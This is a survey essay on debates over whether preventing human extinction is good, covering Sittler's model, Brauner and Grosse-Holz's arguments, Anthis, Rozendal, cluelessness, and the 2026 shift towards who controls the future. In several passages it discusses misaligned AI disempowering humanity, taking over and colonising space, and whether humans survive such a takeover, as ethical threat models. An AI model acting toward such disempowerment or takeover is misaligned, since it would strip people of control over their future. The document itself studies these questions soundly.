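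The 2023 forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* extends the objection to s-risks. It quotes Lukas Gloor, who expects most future suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before compassionate people gain control, rather than from decisions made after careful reflection. It also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who describes two ways this could happen. Settlers might spread too far apart to coordinate before humanity has reflected together on its values, or AI agents might permanently disempower humans. Gloor still thinks option value makes reducing extinction risk noticeably more important, because long, careful reflection could turn up new facts that change which risks of suffering seem worst.

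One reader of the post thought that even this overestimates reflection. Humans who deliberated carefully might still accept enormous s-risks for enormous benefits, or endorse harsh retribution. The reader trusted the argument mainly when the person keeping the option open would also be the one using it.

### What pessimists should do

A pessimist might conclude from this that extinction would be better, but the 2023 post and Sittler both reject trying to make extinction more likely. An attempt to destroy the world would violate the preferences of very many people, and Sittler thinks pessimists may do better by cooperating with them than fighting them.

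His reason is that opposing efforts cancel out. Suppose optimists spend 100 units of effort on reducing extinction risk, pessimists spend 40 on increasing it, and both kinds of effort are equally effective. The net effect is 60 units of risk reduction. If each side instead moved 40 units to improving the quality of life in the future, the effect on extinction risk would be the same, and 80 units would go to something both sides want. Sittler takes this idea of moral trade partly from the writer Brian Tomasik. Pessimists would accept humanity's spread into space, and optimists would give more weight to preventing suffering. One weakness of the bargain is that pessimists would give up their opposition now, while much of what they got in return would depend on people who are not yet alive. Oesterheld mentions another essay by Tomasik that gives reasons besides the gains from trade for being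 nice to other value systems.

To improve Q(t) without much affecting P(t), Sittler suggests promoting concern for powerless beings, or moral enhancement (making people morally better). He also recommends work on political stability and coordination, which could prevent long conflicts and help moral progress continue. A pessimist has more reason to hesitate over this last proposal, because preventing major wars also makes extinction less likely. The improvement in quality would have to outweigh the harm of prolonging a future that might still be bad.

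In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on the choice between preventing extinction and improving the future. In *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, its organiser, Tremlett (2025), listed the 2023 post as a case for devoting at least some effort to improving the future. Tremlett thought one of the biggest considerations was whether any way of improving the future is as robustly valuable as reducing extinction risk.

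## Later answers on whether survival is good, 2018 to 2026

Later authors took up the two halves of Sittler's essay separately. Thorstad and Muñoz Morán built on its model of extinction risk. The debate over whether the future would be good has mostly developed from the 2018 article by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who thank Sittler for comments. Anthis's *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022) surveys earlier work from Beckstead to a 2021 rebuttal by Anthony DiGiovanni, including the 2018 article, but does not mention Sittler.

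Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing extinction risk from causes other than AI is good in expectation on most moral views that judge actions by their consequences. They assume that if humanity survives, nearly all future beings will live in scenarios where humans or their successors settle space. They therefore mainly ask whether that expansion would be good.

### Projecting today's world into space

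Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine present-day civilisation, with its farms and wildlife, spreading to other planets. They think most human lives are worth living, since most people in nearly every country report being happy. They concede that such reports are only moderate evidence, and that the suffering of the worst-off might outweigh everyone else's contentment. They expect factory farming to end or improve. Wild animals are the larger problem, because there are between a hundred million and ten billion insects and spiders for every human alive today.

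Their model gives a positive total if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative total if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. In an example with invented figures, an insect has a millionth of a human's neurons, so its weight is one millionth under the first rule and one thousandth under the second. If there are 100,000 such insects per person, together they count as a tenth of a person under the first rule and as a hundred people under the second. If a human life is worth +1 and an insect life −0.5 before weighting, the total per person is +0.95 under the first rule and −49 under the second.

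Several other inputs could also reverse the projection's sign, including how well insects' lives go and whether humanity eventually improves them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have low confidence in all of these inputs and do not base their conclusion on the projection.

### Agents who share, ignore or oppose our values

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's more general argument compares what future agents will want for others with what people today would want after ideal reflection. The two sets of preferences might match, be unrelated, or be opposed, with future agents seeking exactly what we would consider bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think opposition is by far the least likely. If future agents reflect carefully, they will do so with more time, knowledge and intelligence than we have, which should bring their values closer to those we would reach after ideal reflection. If their values drift at random,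 there are vastly more ways to be indifferent to what we care about than to be against it. For example, an AI that wants only paperclips doesn't aim to make anyone miserable.

Although some people are cruel, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most would prefer others to be happy, all else being equal. Societies also ban many ways of hurting people without requiring everyone to help, which makes cruel wishes harder to act on. Since future agents will have powerful technology, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect far more resources to go into deliberately creating happiness than suffering.

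The argument's weak point is harm that nobody intends. Factory farming makes chickens suffer, even though the farmers' aim is to produce cheap meat. Suppose agents share our values in 30% of futures, are hostile in 1%, and are indifferent in the other 69%. If futures with friendly agents are worth +100 and those with hostile agents −100, the expected value is 29 plus 0.69 times the value of an indifferent future. The total is negative if indifferent futures are worse than about −42, even though hostile agents are thirty times rarer than friendly ones.

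Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that minds designed to be happy would produce much more welfare per unit of resources than minds designed for work would produce suffering. They also suggest that digital workers may not share animals' bias towards pain, because these minds would be designed rather than evolved. Pain may have evolved to be more intense than pleasure because a single injury can reduce an animal's chances of reproducing far more than a single meal can improve them. Nobody knows, though, what a designed mind's default level of welfare would be.

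The reply assumes that good outcomes are fairly easy to produce on purpose. Anthis lists a possible asymmetry in complexity as a consideration against this, since a good life may need many things to go right, while intense pain alone can make a life bad. If a good future requires ten independent conditions and agents secure each with 80% probability, they get all ten only about 11% of the time. Agents who roughly share our values might then produce much less value than the argument assumes. The objection has less force for someone who thinks simple happiness is enough.

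### What extinction would leave behind

Comparing survival with extinction requires a value for extinction too, and Sittler's equation implicitly sets it at zero. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that the universe might not stay empty. Another species could evolve a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable, or extraterrestrials could settle the region that humans would have settled. If p is the chance of such a replacement, then

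value of preventing extinction = value of human expansion − p × value of the replacement

Suppose human expansion would create 4 units of good and 5 of bad, for a net value of −1. If nothing would replace humans after extinction, a pessimist should regard preventing extinction as harmful. The table shows how that changes if whatever replaces humans has a worse balance of good to bad.

| Replacement for humanity | Good and bad created | Net value | Chance | Value of preventing extinction |
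|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0 | – | −1 |
| Worse balance, same scale | 3 and 6 | −3 | 50% | −1 + 1.5 = +0.5 |
| Worse balance, a third of the scale | 1 and 2 | −1 | 50% | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Worse balance, same scale, but unlikely | 3 and 6 | −3 | 10% | −1 + 0.3 = −0.7 |

For a pessimist to favour prevention on this ground alone, the replacement has to be more than 1/p times as bad as human expansion, where p is the chance of replacement. That means more than twice as bad if p is 50%, and more than ten times as bad if p is 10%. This is demanding, because a successor species would probably start millions of years later and reach less of the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's derivation also includes the possibility that aliens indifferent to what humans care about might create less of both good and bad. They think humans should prefer human expansion because the values people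 would hold after reflection probably depend on human culture and brains, but several readers of their draft said they expected their own reflected values not to depend on these.

Accounting for what might replace humanity can raise or lower the value an optimist places on preventing extinction. If human expansion is worth +10 and there is a 50% chance of a replacement worth +8, preventing extinction is worth 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. If the replacement would be bad, preventing extinction is worth more than 10. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that pessimists should adjust considerably and optimists only moderately, so someone evenly split between the two views should become more favourable to prevention.

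Human descendants might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Assuming that only suffering counts, Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that there is a 20% chance the universe already contains beings or things that matter morally, and that, if so, a quarter of altruistic effort would go into helping them. They also guess that future agents will spend forty times as much on altruism as on its opposite. On these guesses, descendants would relieve about twice as much suffering as they deliberately caused. The result depends heavily on this ratio. At 20 to 1 the two amounts would be equal, and at 10 to 1 descendants would cause twice as much suffering as they relieved.

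### When the replacement is an AI

A pandemic that killed everyone might leave Earth without a technological civilisation for millions of years, or for good. A misaligned AI that removed humanity would remain, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think it would probably colonise space, perhaps creating many digital minds as tools without caring how they felt. On their view, p in the formula is close to 1. If human expansion is worth −1 and the AI's expansion −3, keeping humans in control is worth +2. A pessimist about humanity can therefore favour AI alignment (trying to give AI systems the goals their makers intend) while doubting the value of preventing pandemics.

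This depends on the AI's future being worse. If that future is worth −0.5, keeping humans in control is worth −0.5 too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that on nearly all moral views, a future shaped by human values would be better than one shaped by arbitrary goals. Anthis considers the comparison extremely unclear if the only aim is to minimise suffering.

Lukas Gloor examined these questions in 2018 for people whose main concern is preventing bad outcomes. In passages that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, he tentatively judges that preventing extinction makes vast suffering more likely, and that its benefits for stability and civilised values do not fully offset this. He makes an exception for AI alignment, because failed alignment can leave a powerful civilisation that is indifferent to suffering.

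Alignment could still backfire from this standpoint. Because people value the existence of minds, an AI with almost the right values might fill space with them. But it might misunderstand what makes their lives go well. An AI with arbitrary goals would have less reason to create minds at all. It is therefore important to develop alignment methods that fail safely, and to delay giving any AI a complete and final set of values.

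Others who give priority to suffering disagree about whether to prevent extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Tomasik, who no longer supports efforts to reduce extinction risks other than AI, and the philosopher David Pearce, who argues that only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals.

### Splitting confidence between moral views

Someone unsure whether the total view is right could weight the implications of each moral view by their confidence in it. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, examines this approach for the total view and asymmetric views, on which bad lives count for more than good ones. On the most extreme asymmetric view, creating a miserable person makes things worse, but creating a happy person adds nothing.

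Suppose a future contains 100 lives at +1 and 5 at −1. The total view values it at +95 and the extreme asymmetric view at −5. Someone who gives each view 50% confidence gets an average of 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × (−5) = +45, which seems to clearly favour survival. This average assumes that a unit of value on one view equals a unit on the other, but neither view includes a way to convert between them. If each miserable life on the asymmetric view counts as a loss of 100 of the total view's units, the asymmetric value of this future becomes −500 and the average becomes −202.5.

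A larger population raises the stakes by the same factor on both views, so it does not settle the disagreement between them. With a thousand times as many lives, the verdicts become +95,000 and −5,000 at the original exchange rate. The total view would eventually outweigh a rival that capped how good or bad an outcome could be, but asymmetric views need not have such a cap.

The total view also implies that a world with vast numbers of people in agony is better than a world of blissful people, provided the first also contains enough lives barely worth living. Many philosophers find this implication, called the Very Repugnant Conclusion, very hard to accept. Rejecting it is one way to arrive at a disvalue-focused view.

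Rozendal gives a reason for reducing extinction risk that can hold even if the future would be worse than extinction. Measures against pandemics or nuclear war also prevent disasters that humanity would survive, after which survivors might rebuild with worse values. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the future is worth −10, and the future after such a disaster is worth −12. Preventing a disaster that would have killed everyone then does 10 units of harm, and preventing one that humanity would have survived does 2 units of good. Prevention is good on balance if fewer than one in six of the disasters prevented would have caused extinction.

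Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar argument and put the long-term benefit of preventing such lesser catastrophes at about half that of preventing extinction. They add that this work often improves international cooperation. Even so, they think someone who focuses strongly on disvalue and has settled, unusual moral views would probably find targeted work on extinction risk neutral or unexciting. They call the overall case "robustly positive" across many moral views, though not all. The benefit from averting lesser catastrophes also has little bearing on misaligned AI, which they consider more likely to cause complete extinction than a disaster from which humanity recovers.

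### Anthis's case against strong optimism

Anthis thinks the 2018 article left out many relevant arguments and cites DiGiovanni's rebuttal in support. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* tries to list them all, with the best support for each and the best reply to it.

The strongest evidence for optimism is that violence, poverty and disease have long been declining, and that people mostly want good things and gain by cooperating. Anthis replies that this progress has mainly benefited humans, while future populations may consist largely of small digital minds with no political power and nothing to trade. Factory farming is a warning because it grew during the same period. Agents might also threaten to torture simulated minds to extract concessions, though a threat that works need not be carried out.

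Anthis also returns to Sittler's question about powerless beings, asking whether those who can suffer will be able to protect themselves. If digital workers can do their jobs without being able to suffer, most beings with feelings may be in charge of their own lives. If suffering turns out to be useful in a worker, or if minds with feelings are cheap to make and easy to control, it is more likely that most will not be in charge of their own lives.

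Anthis scored each argument, then tried several ways of combining those scores or other people's. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe how the total varies with the scores and the method of combining them, not how likely the future is to be bad. Many of the arguments also overlap, so the same evidence can easily be counted twice.

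Anthis concludes that preventing extinction must be highly valuable, not just slightly better than nothing, to take priority. This conclusion does not require the future to be bad, because preventing extinction competes with other ways of helping the long-term future, such as widening moral concern to animals and digital minds.

*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a report for a contest in criticising popular claims, also argues against the optimistic view. Its authors started with little background knowledge and committed to the critical side before studying the question, so the report is more useful as a collection of objections than as an independent verdict. They give their own credences separately.

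### How confident does an optimist have to be?

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint posted in the same month as the Forum's debate week, examines the case where nobody can predict whether the distant future will be good. It cites evidence that the accuracy of expert political forecasts falls towards chance within about five years, whereas arguments for the value of survival assume good lives for 100 million years or more. Under what it calls strong cluelessness, every possible utopia is matched by an equally likely dystopia, so the expected value of the long-term future is zero.

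The preprint applies this to an earlier estimate for a $250 billion programme to strengthen health systems, which was supposed to cut the risk of biological extinction this century by a relative 1%. The original calculation counted 10¹⁶ future life-years at stake. Under strong cluelessness, the preprint counts only the roughly 50 years that each of eight billion living people would lose, or 4 × 10¹¹ life-years. The cost per life-year saved is then 25,000 times as high, and on all but one of the estimates it exceeds $100, the preprint's figure for the best global health charities.

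Weak cluelessness allows for some evidence about whether the future will be good or bad overall. The preprint considers a hundred possible futures, ranging from one where all lives are good to one where all are bad, and shifts probability towards the better half. In the simplest version of this model, the expected value is roughly (p − 0.5) × N, where N is the number of future lives and p is the probability that good lives outnumber bad ones. The next table gives the p at which, by this approximation, the future is worth 10¹⁴ good lives, the preprint's threshold for astronomical value.

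| Future lives, N | Probability required, p |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 60% |
| 10¹⁶ | 51% |
| 10¹⁸ | 50.01% |
| 10²⁴ | 50.00000001% |

For the health programme, *Axiological Cluelessness* finds that a 50.1% probability that the future is good is enough to outperform the charities on four of the six estimates. With 10¹⁶ life-years at stake, that probability gives an expected gain of about 10¹³ life-years, 25 times what people alive today stand to lose. The preprint concludes that the case for reducing extinction risk is fairly robust. But at 49.9% the same formula gives an expected loss of 10¹³ life-years, and nobody has evidence about the next million years that can distinguish 49.9% from 50.1%.

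The claim of perfect symmetry can also be challenged, because inaccurate forecasts of particular events do not show that good and bad futures are equally likely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that agents try to get what they want and seldom want misery for its own sake, which is a general reason to expect good futures to be more likely. Someone who gives that argument even a little weight is not strongly clueless, though the possibility of unintended harm could still outweigh it.

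### The shift towards who guides the future

By 2026 many people who prioritize the long-term future were worrying less about extinction and more about who would hold power. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, gives as one reason that AI systems understand human aims better than many had expected, so an AI with wholly alien goals seems less likely. Another is that AI has advanced gradually enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it. Hutchinson is wary of following the trend too far, because extinction is clearly permanent, while most other effects of what we do now fade within centuries.

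Replying to Hutchinson, MacAskill argued that extinction is very unlikely in the relevant sense, which is that Earth-originating life never reaches the stars. He thinks AI would still spread through space in essentially all cases where it disempowers humanity, and that another technological species would probably evolve if a pandemic killed everyone. He gave less than a 1% chance to such an event by 2100, and more than 50% to an event that significantly changes how valuable the resulting civilisation is.

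If MacAskill is right, making sure that some civilisation spreads would add little value. Raising the probability from 99% to 100% increases the expected value of the future by about 1%, while making that civilisation 10% better increases it by 10%. Which is better to work on also depends on how hard each would be, and MacAskill's figures are personal judgements. One commenter asked whether they account for technologies that could destroy all life on Earth.

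MacAskill also thinks the human species would probably survive an AI takeover, because a powerful AI would need almost none of its resources to keep some people alive. Another commenter thought there were compelling arguments that humans would die out. This disagreement matters a great deal for people alive now but much less for MacAskill's point about the long run, since AI would shape the future either way.

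Ben Millwood answered Hutchinson's worry about permanence. Preventing extinction this century has an enormous effect on the distant future only if we live in a time of perils, a period of high risk that will end. People who expect it to end usually argue that humanity will settle space and become too widely scattered for any one disaster to reach everyone. But settlers that scattered may also be too far apart for anyone to reform their values and institutions, so a bad society could last too.
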